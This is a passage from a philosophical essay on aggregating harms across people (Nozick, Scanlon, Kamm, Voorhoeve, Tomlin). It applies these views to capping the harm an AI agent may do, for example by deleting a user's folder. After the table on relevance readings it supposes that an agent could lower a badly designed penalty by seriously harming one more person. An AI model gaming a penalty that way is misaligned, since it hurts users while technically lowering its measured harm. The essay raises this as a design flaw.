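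Parfit used the difference between levels and losses to question what people really believe about small harms. People may say that we should always save one person from a much greater harm before saving any number from much smaller ones. Parfit asked whether they would save one person with arthritis from going blind if they could instead save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater loss, so the largest-complaint rule favors the one. But whoever is not helped will end up with both conditions, so the one would be no worse off than each of the many. Anyone who would help the many does not think that the greatest loss always comes first. Parfit suggested that, at most, she thinks it comes first when the person who suffers it would also be the worst off.

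His example matters for P because the case specifies what people lose but not how well off they are. Someone who wants to spare the owner of the folder may be picturing a person whom the loss would leave worse off than everyone else. If so, she is relying on maximin, and her reaction does not support a limit on what the agent may take from people who would still be better off than others after the loss.

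### Nozick's side constraints

Nozick shared Rawls's objection to utilitarianism but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a society contains only individuals and is not itself a being that makes a sacrifice now and enjoys the benefit later. When we use one person for the benefit of others, we have simply done something to him for their sake. For Nozick, imposing a loss on someone to achieve a better distribution is open to the same objection as doing so to achieve a larger total. He would therefore reject a principle that takes 50 from Y to keep X at 10.

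According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nozick did not clearly separate two claims. The first is that "no moral balancing act can take place among us", so a greater gain to others cannot justify sacrificing a person. The second is that anyone who imposes the sacrifice wrongs that person. The first does not imply the second. If the benefit to ten thousand users does not justify deleting one user's folder, an AI agent lacks one possible justification for deleting it, but something else must explain why the deletion is wrong. Nozick's explanation was that imposing a sacrifice fails to respect the person sacrificed as a separate person with only one life to lead. The entry calls this explanation suggestive but not compelling.

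If the explanation succeeds, it gives us what Nozick called side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal and are not themselves goals to promote. For example, a side constraint against killing innocent people forbids killing one even to stop a murderer from killing three others. Nozick's view therefore seems to support a cap, which has the same structure. An agent with a cap of 50 may not impose a harm of 60 on one person, however many harms elsewhere that would prevent.

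It is unclear whether Nozick's argument covers side effects. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs uses the patient, because the others need those organs. The agent in P does not need the owner of the folder. It needs the disk space, and would be better placed if he had never stored anything there. If separateness forbids only using people, it does not forbid most side effects. But Nozick intended it to also forbid imposing losses on one person for the sake of others, and the deletion in P imposes such a loss.

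Even the broader constraint does not depend on how much harm the agent does. Suppose users have a right not to have their files deleted without permission, but no right to a particular speed of service. The agent must then spare the folder in P and in R, and would have to do so even if the owner would lose only 6. If the terms of service allow the operator to clear old files, the owner has given up that right, and the agent may delete the folder even if he would lose 60. An agent might also reorganise someone's files against her wishes and leave her better off. Her h_i would be zero, so no cap could forbid this, but Nozick wanted rights to protect people's choices even when interference would do them good.

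Unlike the earlier arguments, the constraint can explain how the agent could act wrongly in S even if it chose the lesser harm. If S is a choice between deleting one person's files and deleting another's, either deletion violates a right. The urgency of the update would not excuse the deletion, and on Nozick's view the agent should leave the server unprotected unless somebody consents. But the same reasoning forbids both deletions if the losses are 6 and 7, although a cap of 50 would allow either. It also forbids both options in Q if each involves deleting files, whereas the cap allows the agent to harm the three.

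At one point, Nozick weakened the constraint by allowing people to cross someone's boundaries without consent if they fully compensate the victim. This version does limit the amount of harm, but the victim's net loss must be zero, as it was when separateness meant that no loss could go uncompensated. Elsewhere Nozick returned to requiring consent. He also left open whether rights might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but that exception would depend on how much others stood to lose and would not set a limit on how much one person may suffer.

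Nozick also did not give a full account of which rights people have. He relied on his readers to agree that they include rights against killing, assault, maiming and enslavement. A designer could decide that an agent probably violates someone's rights whenever it harms that person by more than 50, and use a cap as a rough substitute for a list of rights. The designer would have to take that number from the law, from what users had agreed to or from her own judgement, because it does not follow from the separateness of persons.

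*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The objection is strong in cases like P. The separateness of persons is a good reason not to let totals decide everything, but we would need a further argument to show that a large enough benefit to others never matters.

### Adding up without merging people

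Several philosophers deny that the separateness of persons counts against adding up harms at all. Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, complains that people often accuse utilitarianism of ignoring separateness but rarely explain the charge. He divides it into two objections, one to the claim that different people's harms can add up to a worse outcome, and the other to the claim that such a sum can settle what we may do. An objection to the sum rule needs only the second, as Parfit allowed in his reply to Taurek.

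In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* (1993), Brink defends a form of utilitarianism that adds up benefits but gives more weight to the same benefit when it goes to someone worse off, an approach now known as the priority view. This version avoids Rawls's complaint that utilitarians care only indirectly about how satisfaction is distributed. In *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (2020), Brink argues that separateness "poses, rather than resolves" questions about when to add up benefits and harms.

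Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, examines several interpretations of the idea and concludes that none justifies rejecting aggregation. But he uses the word broadly. A review of his later book *Moral Aggregation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition, which covers any combination of morally relevant factors into an objective value. Adding up well-being is only the most familiar kind. Defending aggregation in this broad sense is therefore not enough to defend the summed penalty, which combines harms in one particular way.

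Other defenders of aggregation go further and claim that the separateness of persons supports their view. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that a view fully respects separateness only if it counts the torture of five people as five times as bad as the torture of one. If a second victim made the outcome no worse, her suffering would seem not to matter in its own right. *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares the utilitarian to an art lover who values each painting separately. He may think it worth sacrificing one painting to save others and still regret losing that one, so adding up the paintings' value does not show that he regards them as interchangeable.

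The best reply starts from the fact that people, unlike paintings, can understand reasons and demand them. We can therefore ask whether an act is justifiable to the person it affects, as well as whether it produces the best result. Steuwer takes this to be central to what separateness means, and holds that a theory which simply adds up everyone's interests leaves this out. When the owner of the folder in P asks why he should lose 60, each of the other users can answer only that she would otherwise lose 0.01.

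This reply also avoids the Paretian result. If one user would lose 60 and another only 10, the first can give the second a good reason to accept the smaller loss, even without compensation. The reply requires that any case for adding up losses be one that the person with the greatest loss could not reasonably dismiss, but it does not require Taurek's conclusion that numbers never matter, which Steuwer rejects.

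But the owner of the folder in R can ask the same question, and the other users have no better answer for him. Yet a cap of 50 does not protect him.

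## Scanlon's transmitter room and the comparison of individual complaints

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around the kind of question the owner of the folder asks. His best-known example is about Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm and mashed his hand, and it keeps giving him very painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is showing a World Cup match to a large audience, and the match has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits.

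Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, whether one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching. Someone who decides by adding up losses cannot agree, because if each viewer loses something by missing fifteen minutes of football, a large enough audience will lose more in total than Jones does.

### Reasonable rejection

Scanlon held that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He used "principle" to mean a general rule about how people may treat each other. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle just because it is bad for her, since every alternative may be worse for someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reasonable person withdraws her objection when she sees that another person's is more pressing.

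Scanlon also restricted the reasons that people may give. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which draws on his theory, lists three conditions: reasons must be personal, individual and generic. A personal reason concerns how a principle would affect someone who has to live with it. Scanlon thought that some of our reasons not to fill the Grand Canyon with trash have nothing to do with the effect on anyone, but he placed them outside the part of morality he was describing. A generic reason is one that anybody in the same position would have.

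The condition that reasons must be individual rules out adding up people's complaints. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so a viewer can complain that she will miss part of the match, but not that millions of others will miss it too.

Scanlon explained this restriction in *Contractualism and Justification*, an essay in *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (Stepanians and Frauchiger 2021). He recalled his reaction to Peter Singer's argument that people ought to give money for famine relief. He was troubled less by the badness of starvation in general than by his failure to respond to starving people's reasons for wanting his help. He concluded that when we wrong people in this way, we fail someone who has a good objection to what we did, and a sum of harms to different people is not any one person's objection. He admitted that he also wanted to avoid the conclusions that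 adding up harms leads to in cases like that of Jones.

Some personal reasons are not about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Someone can reasonably reject the first because of how it treats her, even if she would lose no more under it than another person would under the second. Members of an ethnic group could raise this objection to an agent that always cleared their folders, although h_i, the measure of harm in cases P to S, would not reflect it. The largest-complaint rule compares only what people lose, so it simplifies Scanlon's theory.

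### Jones and one viewer at a time

To decide about Jones, we compare a principle that tells the rescuer to turn off the transmitter with one that lets her wait until the match ends. Jones objects to the second because it would leave him in agony for another hour. Each viewer objects to the first because she would miss fifteen minutes of the match. Her objection is much weaker than his, so she withdraws it if she is reasonable. No individual has an objection as strong as Jones's, so it is wrong to make him wait.

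A viewer could check this by asking which of the two losses she would choose for herself. Scanlon later discussed a test like this but did not endorse it. The test is appealing because it compares the strength of two reasons without relying on a moral judgement. Van Gils (2019) points out in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* that Scanlon did not object to adding up losses within one life. If rescuing Jones meant that one viewer would miss fifteen minutes of every match for the rest of her life, she could combine those losses into a single complaint.

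Jones's protection depends on what each other person stands to lose. Suppose the transmitter also carried an alarm signal for a hospital, and one patient would die if it went off for fifteen minutes. Jones would then have to wait, although his pain would be exactly the same. On the other hand, if he had only a cramp in his hand and the rescue would cause nothing worse than a flicker on each screen, he would still have the strongest objection. The comparison does not set a level of suffering that Jones must never reach. It prevents other people from leaving him to suffer so that each of them can avoid something less bad. (An agent that measured harm against inaction would face a further difficulty, because Jones is already receiving the shocks.)

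### Testing the comparison on Q, R and S

The difference between this reasoning and a cap is clearest in Case R. A cap of 50 lets the agent take 45 from one person to spare ten thousand others 0.01 each. On Scanlon's comparison, the agent must spare that person, because his objection is 4,500 times as strong as anyone else's.

In Q, the agent chooses between imposing a loss of 60 on one person and a loss of 40 on each of three. Comparing individual complaints gives the same result as a cap of 50, but the agent spares the one person because 60 is more than 40. If each of the three stood to lose 61, the agent would have to harm the one instead, whereas the cap would forbid both options.

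In S, either one person loses 60 or another loses 70. The person who would lose 60 cannot reasonably reject a principle that requires the agent to choose the smaller loss, because the alternative is worse for the other person. So the agent does nothing wrong by choosing 60. Both options could be wrong, as the cap implies, only if every available principle were open to reasonable rejection. Nagel thought this might be true of aid to the very poor, because any principle may seem to the rich to require too much of them or seem to the poor to do too little for them. But even if S were such a case, Nagel's point would not supply a number for the cap, because it depends on what each side can accept given what the other faces.

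A cap is a principle, so a designer could ask whether anyone could reasonably reject it. The person in R could reject a cap that leaves the agent to minimise the total loss among the permitted options, because he would lose 45, whereas under the largest-complaint rule nobody would lose more than a hundredth. The designer could answer him by telling the agent to follow the largest-complaint rule below the cap. But whenever some option keeps everyone's loss under 50, the option with the smallest maximum loss does too, so the cap would change the agent's choice only in cases like S, where every option gives someone a loss above the cap.

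Scanlon's theory does offer one argument for a fixed limit. He noted that people have reason to want assurance that others will not interfere with them, as well as reason to object to each act of interference. A user who knows that no agent will harm her by more than 50 can plan around that limit. Scanlon explained rights to privacy and free expression in a similar way, as norms that protect important interests while placing a tolerable burden on others. A designer could defend a cap as a norm of this kind. She would have to set its level by asking how much the assurance is worth to people and how much providing it would burden others. Scanlon also expected the content of such norms to change with circumstances.

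### Nearly equal harms

The largest-complaint rule becomes hard to accept when the smaller harms are almost as bad as the greatest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example suggested by Parfit's work, in which either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years or a million people will each suffer it for one day less than that. The first person has the strongest individual complaint, because he would suffer a day longer than anyone else and an extra day of agony is a serious burden. Under a rule based only on the strongest complaint, we must therefore spare him and let the million suffer.

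A defender of the rule can accept this. She can also say that the strength of a complaint need not increase in proportion to the loss of welfare, so that a century of agony and a century minus a day give people equally strong grounds for rejecting a principle. The complaints would then be tied, and the number of people might be allowed to break the tie. But a utilitarian will reply that a day of agony is no less bad when it comes at the end of a century of agony.

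The entry also describes a suggestion that comes closer to a cap. Some burdens are so severe that a person would find them unacceptable whatever happened to anyone else, and when we cannot avoid imposing such burdens, we should impose them on as few people as possible. To apply this, an agent would need a level above which a loss is unacceptable. If the level were 50, the agent would spare the one person in Q, because nobody in the group of three would lose that much. In S, it could choose either option, because each would impose an unacceptable loss on one person. But the suggestion gives no way to find the level, and it requires the agent to count people, which Scanlon had hoped to avoid.

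### Breaking ties by number

Numbers are harder to ignore when everyone faces the same harm. Suppose A is on one rock, B and C are on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. If she compares people one at a time, A's objection to drowning is as strong as B's or C's. A coin toss would give each of them an even chance of rescue, and any other procedure would give someone less, so a coin toss may seem the only procedure that nobody could reasonably reject. Taurek said he would toss a coin in such a case, but Scanlon thought the lifeguard ought to save B and C.

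Scanlon took his argument from Frances Kamm. If only A and B were in danger, their claims would balance, and the lifeguard could save either. When C joins B, a principle that still lets the lifeguard save either side permits the same choices as if C were not there. C can complain, on her own behalf, that this principle takes no account of her life. The claims of A and B still balance, and C's claim breaks the tie. According to Scanlon, this reasoning doesn't add up claims, because the complaint belongs to C alone.

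An agent that follows the largest-complaint rule would need something like this argument. If it must impose a harm of 60 on one person or on each of five, the largest complaint is 60 either way, so the rule alone doesn't favor either option. With the tie-break, the agent should harm the one. But the results become strange if any remaining complaint, however small, can break a tie. If the agent must impose a harm of 60 on one of two people, and choosing the second would also delay a third person's work by a moment, that delay would decide which of the two is harmed.

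Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument itself relies on adding up claims. C's claim is no stronger than A's, and if C were alone on her rock, their claims would be tied. C's claim decides the matter only because B is there too, and B's claim already offsets A's. Only B's and C's claims together, therefore, outweigh A's. Yet Scanlon's theory, as Otsuka describes it in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, bars any appeal to the combined claims of different people.

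The dispute is about what it means to compare people one at a time. Kamm (2005) responded in *Aggregation and two moral methods* by distinguishing different conceptions of that method. If the lifeguard must compare each person on one rock with each person on the other, ignoring everyone else, C can at best tie. If C may point out the difference her presence makes when the others are also considered, she can break the tie, but the strength of her case then depends on who else is on her rock. Otsuka's objection seems right to the extent that C's argument would fail without B, even though C speaks only for herself.

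Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, raised a different objection to Kamm and Scanlon's view that equal treatment requires each person's presence to make a difference. He compared rescues to elections in which each person in danger votes for her own survival. Under majority rule, the side with more votes wins. Under unanimity rule, a side wins only if everyone votes for it, and any disagreement counts as a tie. Both rules satisfy Anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters exchange preferences. Neither rule gives any voter special influence, so both treat voters as equals.

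Majority rule also satisfies a condition called Responsiveness, which means that one more vote for either side will break a tie, but unanimity rule does not. If Al wants one thing and Bob wants another, unanimity rule leaves them tied even when Cait sides with Bob. This still treats Cait as an equal, because her vote has the same power as Al's or Bob's. If Al and Bob had agreed, she could have forced a tie by voting against them, which majority rule would not let her do. Muñoz concluded that the tie-breaking argument assumes Responsiveness and that equality does not require it.

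The tie-break remains a very plausible moral judgement. Muñoz finds Responsiveness plausible and Taurek's view extreme, but he argues that a person can reject the tie-break without thinking that anyone matters less. Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* also defends saving the larger group without adding up claims, on the ground that the people in danger have a claim to a say in the decision. Muñoz notes that Henning, too, finds Responsiveness plausible and does not try to derive it from impartiality.

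### Scanlon's later view

In 2002, Scanlon admitted that his treatment of numbers was the part of the book he found "least satisfactory" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). He revised it in his essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's collection. He still held that only a personal reason can be a ground for rejecting a principle, but he now thought he had been "too hasty" in concluding that other people's reasons can count only one at a time when we ask whether the rejection is reasonable.

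Scanlon considered a choice between rescuing a group of five and a group of twenty. Each of the five has a strong reason to want a principle that would save her, but twenty people have equally strong reasons on the other side, so Scanlon thought it would be unreasonable for her to insist. Any one of the twenty could therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the five instead of the twenty, and so saving the five would be wrong. On this argument, a reasonable person would take into account how many people have strong reasons, without treating twenty deaths as one very large loss that somebody suffers.

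Scanlon still held that Jones is in such pain that he can reasonably insist on an immediate rescue, even though many people have a reason to want the broadcast to continue. He denied that the viewers' reasons add up to a total that grows without limit as the audience grows. He said he had earlier excluded numbers altogether largely because he supposed they could matter only by adding up in this way.

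The change also answers an objection from Parfit. If only the size of each person's loss mattered, a person would have to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more years of life from it than the donor would lose. Scanlon agreed that this was hard to accept and replied that the size of a loss is only one of the things that make a reason sufficient for rejecting a principle. How badly off people would be without help and whether they had a chance to avoid the burden can also matter.

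But the revised theory provides an agent with much less guidance. The agent must judge whether a person's reason is sufficient in the circumstances, rather than compare two losses and spare the person with the greater one. Scanlon acknowledged that this looks more like a moral judgement than a simple comparison of strength did. In R, the person who would lose 45 can presumably still insist, as Jones can. In Q, it is unclear whether someone who would lose 60 can reasonably insist when three others would lose 40 each. Scanlon said only that numbers matter in some cases and not in others, perhaps because some reasons are not "relevant" to others, as Kamm puts it. The earlier theory supported the largest-complaint rule, while the later one supports no exact rule, and neither contains a fixed limit on harm.

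### Doubts about the verdict

The later theory has no separate measure of how strong a reason is, so it relies more on our convictions about cases, and not everyone shares Scanlon's conviction about Jones. In a half-joking blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) supposed that some Harvard philosophers might turn off the transmitter but doubted that most people would agree. He offered no evidence, and most of the replies were jokes.

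Some replies were serious, however. One reader pointed out that in practice nobody could know that Jones's injury would not get worse, since the shocks might affect his heart. People who want to rescue him at once may be responding to that risk, even though Scanlon stipulated that it doesn't exist. Another reader noted that Jones is suffering a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. Someone who thinks preventing harm matters more than providing benefits could side with Jones without objecting to adding up harms and benefits. Parfit would add that Jones is also much worse off than any of the viewers.

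The same reader thought that our intuitions are unreliable when the numbers are large. Few people feel much difference between a million viewers and a hundred million. If a hundred million people each miss fifteen minutes, they miss 25 million hours in total, or about 2,850 years. Someone who hesitates on hearing this figure is giving weight to a total, and her hesitation counts against Scanlon. But another person might hesitate because she imagines one devoted fan who has waited all his life for this match. Scanlon's method can count that fan's loss if people in his position would generally have it, but the loss will still be smaller than Jones's.

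We can remove the difference between harms and benefits by having the others face a harm too. Suppose nobody is watching television, but freeing Jones would give each of a hundred million people a mild headache for fifteen minutes. Taurek thought that a crowd could not ask a stranger to bear considerable pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser one. A reader who agrees will still free Jones at once, and the distinction between harms and benefits cannot explain her verdict. A reader who changes her mind was probably reacting, in the original case, to the fact that the viewers would lose only some entertainment.

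Van Gils argues that followers of Scanlon can justify the verdict about Jones by limiting which claims may be added together, but only in choices between two groups of people. He prefers a theory that sets no such limit and applies to any number of groups, even though it cannot justify that verdict. Designers of AI agents have a similar reason to want a rule that covers more than two groups, since an agent that needs disk space may be able to take it from dozens of people.

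Case P is more like the headaches case than the football case, because the ten thousand users would each suffer a small harm. A designer who wants to use the Jones case to defend the folder's owner therefore needs the verdict about Jones to still hold if the others would suffer minor pain instead of missing football.

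## Relevance views: when lesser harms may be added up

Someone who would free Jones even if doing so caused a hundred million brief headaches can still think that numbers sometimes matter. She may believe that enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death, although no number of mild headaches does. The sum rule conflicts with her judgment about headaches, and the largest-complaint rule with her judgment about paralysis.

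Tomlin calls any position that accepts both judgments Limited Aggregation. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, rejects two ways a designer might try to reach it by changing the numbers she adds up. If death counted as infinitely bad, no number of headaches could outweigh it, but no number of cases of paralysis could either, and two deaths would be no worse than one. If instead the total badness of each kind of harm approached a ceiling as more people suffered it, there would eventually be almost no reason to save one more person from a severe disability, so a rescuer should prefer saving n people from severe disability and one from a headache to saving n + 1 people from severe disability. Relevance views instead restrict which harms a rescuer may add together, without changing the size of any harm.

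### How many people hold both judgments

Defenders of limited aggregation often appeal to common sense. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) used an online questionnaire in the UK to check whether people hold both judgments. They asked respondents to advise a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. One always treated a fatal immune disorder, and the other treated either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. Respondents first said which programme should have priority if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure for the two to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

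The researchers analysed the answers of 389 people, all of whom had ranked the three conditions in the expected order of severity. When the alternative was curing the nail disease, 71% answered that no number would be enough, compared with 13% when it was curing paraplegia.

Even so, only 25% to 33% gave the full pattern of limited aggregation, depending on how one classifies people who gave equal priority to two conditions they thought almost equally severe. The share is lower than 71% because many respondents would not prioritize curing 100 people of the fatal disorder even over curing 100 people of paraplegia. Limited aggregation was still more common than its main rivals. Between 10% and 12% would let enough cases of either condition outweigh the fatal disorder, and 12% would let neither do so. But at least 44% gave answers that matched none of these positions. Luptakova and Voorhoeve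 suggest that some of them may agree with Taurek. Around 20% of respondents gave death and paraplegia equal priority despite seeing a substantial difference in severity, which makes sense if a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life.

Older surveys found similar shares, although their designs were less suited to the question. *Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) calculated that about 36% of 42 university students held both judgments in a study that weighed ten deaths against cysts and against benign brain tumours. In a survey of 827 American adults, the figure was about 20%, but the mildest condition was paralysis of one foot, which is hardly trivial. Voorhoeve also considered whether people reject large totals only because they have a poor sense of large numbers. He found this plausible but so far unsupported by empirical evidence.

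A good number of people, not only philosophers, therefore share the two judgments, but there is no consensus on them. A designer cannot say that most of her users would want an agent to follow them.

### From irrelevant utilities to a full rule

Under Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake. In her best-known case, a drug can save A's life, or it can save B's life and cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not determine whether A or B gets the drug. Her principle therefore avoids the strange result of Scanlon's tie-break, in which a moment's delay could determine whom an agent harms.

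Scanlon drew a similar line in *What We Owe to Each Other*. If a lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, he wrote, we may take into account how many people face each. If it is not, we should prevent the more serious harm, whatever the numbers. As Tomlin remarks, this distinction is hard to fit into Scanlon's theory, which Scanlon later revised partly to try to accommodate it.

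Voorhoeve turned the idea into a rule that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argued that it explains why we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. The rule has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
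2. Two people's claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The relevance rule in cases P to S simplifies Voorhoeve's full rule by setting "strong enough" at one half and leaving out how well off people are. An agent following the full rule would need to know its users' overall welfare as well as what each of them stands to lose.

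### What a person may put first

Voorhoeve tries to justify a fraction such as one half by considering when people may put their own claims first. Most of us would not require a person to accept paraplegia to save a stranger's life. Someone facing paraplegia may therefore put her own claim first, so her claim counts against a stranger's claim to be saved from death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches do not count against a death.

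Steuwer adopts this test and explains why people with headaches have no grounds for complaint. They may favour themselves to some extent, but even they may not put their headaches before someone's life, so they can hardly object when a rescuer with no special concern for them declines to do so on their behalf. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, describes the test in terms of sympathy, arguing that we should count a person's claim if we could sympathise with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim.

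Because B may keep his arm rather than save C's life, Taurek inferred that a third party may also save B's arm and let C die. Voorhoeve infers only that B's claim counts. On his view, a rescuer choosing between one arm and one life must still save the life, because C's claim is stronger. Parfit's objection to Taurek, that the permission belongs to B alone, therefore has less force against Voorhoeve's inference.

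Voorhoeve's test still leaves a gap. If a person may not put her own headache first, a stranger has good reason not to either. But it is less clear why a stranger, who has no such partiality, should add her claim to other people's because she may put her own paralysis first. To explain this, Voorhoeve relies on an idea from Nagel. Luptakova and Voorhoeve explain that adding up claims and comparing people one at a time each capture part of what justice requires, and that the rule adds up claims only as far as it can without departing too much from the one-by-one comparison. This describes a compromise but does not show that the limits of self-preference are the right place to draw the line. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, reports that Kamm rejects Voorhoeve's test, and that the philosopher Victor Tadros holds that no fact about self-preference explains relevance, which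 he treats as morally basic.

The test also gives no exact fraction. People who think they ought to give up an arm to save a stranger's life will count fewer claims than people who do not.

### A limit that moves with the alternative

The relevance rule is simple when everyone on the same side would lose the same amount. Suppose one person would lose h under one option, and several people would each lose m under the other. If the fraction is one half, the agent may add up the smaller losses only if m is at least half of h. So it may never impose a loss of more than 2m on one person to spare others a loss of m each. If h is 2m or less, the agent chooses the option with the smaller total loss.

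In P and R, where the others would each lose 0.01, the limit is 0.02. In Q, where they would each lose 40, the limit rises to 80, and the agent takes 60 from the one person.

This does limit what an agent may do to one person, and where the limit applies, it holds no matter how many other people are affected. Unlike a cap, though, it depends on what the other people would lose. Voorhoeve's rationale requires this, because whether a person may insist on her claim depends on what she would be asking someone else to bear.

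Luptakova and Voorhoeve mention another family of limited views that does use a fixed line. On these views, even the smallest gain to people below a certain level of well-being outweighs any gain to people above it. One proposed reason is that harms which seriously obstruct a good life differ in kind from other harms. This comes closer to a cap, but the line is set by how well off people are rather than by how much they lose. An agent could take 60 from a prosperous person and still leave him above the line. If the people on both sides of a choice are below the line, their number and the size of their losses count again. The survey could not distinguish the two kinds of view, so the UK respondents may have had either in mind.

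### Mixed groups

The figure of 2m applies only because all the others lose the same amount, as they do when the service slows down in case P. A real delay would affect users unequally. Most might not notice it, but one might be submitting an exam and another ordering medicine. Tomlin points out that even patients with the same condition suffer from it to different degrees, and he shows that groups whose members face harms of different sizes raise serious problems for relevance views.

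The trouble starts because the phrase "strongest competing claim" in Voorhoeve's fourth clause can be read in two ways. We could compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, which Tomlin calls Anchor by Competition, or with the strongest claim on either side, which he calls Anchor by Strength. To test the two readings, Tomlin supposes that severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. He also supposes that ten people facing severe impairment outweigh one facing death, and ten facing mild impairment outweigh one facing severe impairment.

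His Case 5 is a problem for Anchor by Competition. Group A contains one dying person, and Group B contains ten people facing severe impairment, whose claims together only just outweigh hers. The rescuers should save Group B. Now one person facing mild impairment joins Group A, and a billion people facing mild impairment join Group B. Under Anchor by Competition, the claim of the newcomer to Group A counts because she competes with people facing severe impairment, but the claims of the billion newcomers to Group B don't count because they compete with a dying person. The one added claim is enough to make Group A's claims stronger overall, so the rescuers should now save Group A. This violates the principle Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires that equally strong claims have equal weight in the decision.

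Anchor by Strength avoids this because it compares every claim with the same one, but it fails in Case 7. In that case, Group A contains 100 people facing mild impairment, and Group B contains ten facing severe impairment. A lifeboat crew sets out for Group A, as the rule requires, then learns that Group A also includes a dying person. Mild impairment is not relevant compared with death, so the claims of the other 100 no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, and the crew must turn around and save Group B. This violates Tomlin's Principle of Addition, which holds that an extra claim can never make a group less worth saving.

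We can reproduce both results with an agent that must harm one group or another, keeping the fraction at one half. The relevance rule in cases P to S follows the competition reading.

| Reading | Harm under option X | Harm under option Y | Harm the agent counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 60 to one person | 31 to each of two | 60 or 62 | X |
| Competition, more people affected | 60 to one person, 20 to another | 31 to each of two, 20 to each of a million | 80 or 62 | Y |
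| Strength | 20 to each of five | 31 to each of two | 100 or 62 | Y |
| Strength, one more person affected | 20 to each of five, 60 to another | 31 to each of two | 60 or 62 | X |

In the second row, the agent harms a million and two people to spare two. In the fourth, it switches to option X because X has become worse. If a designer turned this reading into a penalty, the penalty for X would fall from 100 to 60 once X also did a harm of 60 to somebody. An agent trained on this penalty could reduce it by badly hurting one more person.

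Tomlin tries further readings, which fail in other ways. On one, a claim counts if it is at least as strong as some other claim that counts. Suppose rescuers must choose between saving one dying person and saving a very large number of people from mild impairment. On this reading, they should save the dying person. But suppose they could also save one person from mild impairment along with her. That person's claim competes only with equally strong claims, so it counts. All the other claims of that strength then count too, and the rescuers should save the larger group instead. Tomlin suspects that no reading can satisfy both of his principles.

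### Matching claims one after another

In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) replied that the view's internal logic is sound, and she defended the competition reading. But the verdict in Case 5 stands on that reading, so its defenders must accept that a single extra claim can outweigh a billion others of the same strength.

Van Gils and Tomlin changed the procedure by developing a method called Sequential Claims-Matching, the subject of a chapter in van Gils's doctoral thesis. The rescuer starts with the strongest claim and matches it with claims on the other side that are relevant to it. She sets the matched claims aside, takes the strongest one left and repeats the process. Claims too weak to count against a death can therefore count later, against something less severe. Philosophers call this local relevance, because a claim may be relevant to one competing claim and irrelevant to another.

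The method gives sensible answers in both of Tomlin's cases. In Case 5, the claims of the ten people facing severe impairment offset the dying person's claim, and then a billion people facing mild impairment easily outweigh one. In Case 7, the dying person's claim offsets most or all of the strength of the ten claims against her group, and the claims of the 100 people with her then decide the case in the group's favour.

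Local relevance does bring back Kamm's sore throat. Once A's and B's claims offset each other, only the sore throat is left, so it determines who lives. Van Gils and Tomlin accept this result, which Hart quotes them as calling "the smallest caliber bullet" to bite. Hart would rather avoid it, but he also thinks Kamm's principle can exclude too much. Suppose one ward contains a dying person, and another contains a dying person and 100 people who will each lose a hand. Even if no number of lost hands could outweigh a life, Hart thinks 100 of them should determine which of two lives to save. He therefore distinguishes two types of relevance, so that a claim too weak to outweigh a life may still be strong enough to break a tie. Exact ties will be rare for an agent that measures harm on a fine scale, so this dispute matters less to a designer than the next one.

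### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argued that every limited view must accept one of two implausible results. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains the argument with a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. In this example, lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death, while lost limbs are relevant to death. Four lost limbs match one death, and four lost fingers match one case of paraplegia.

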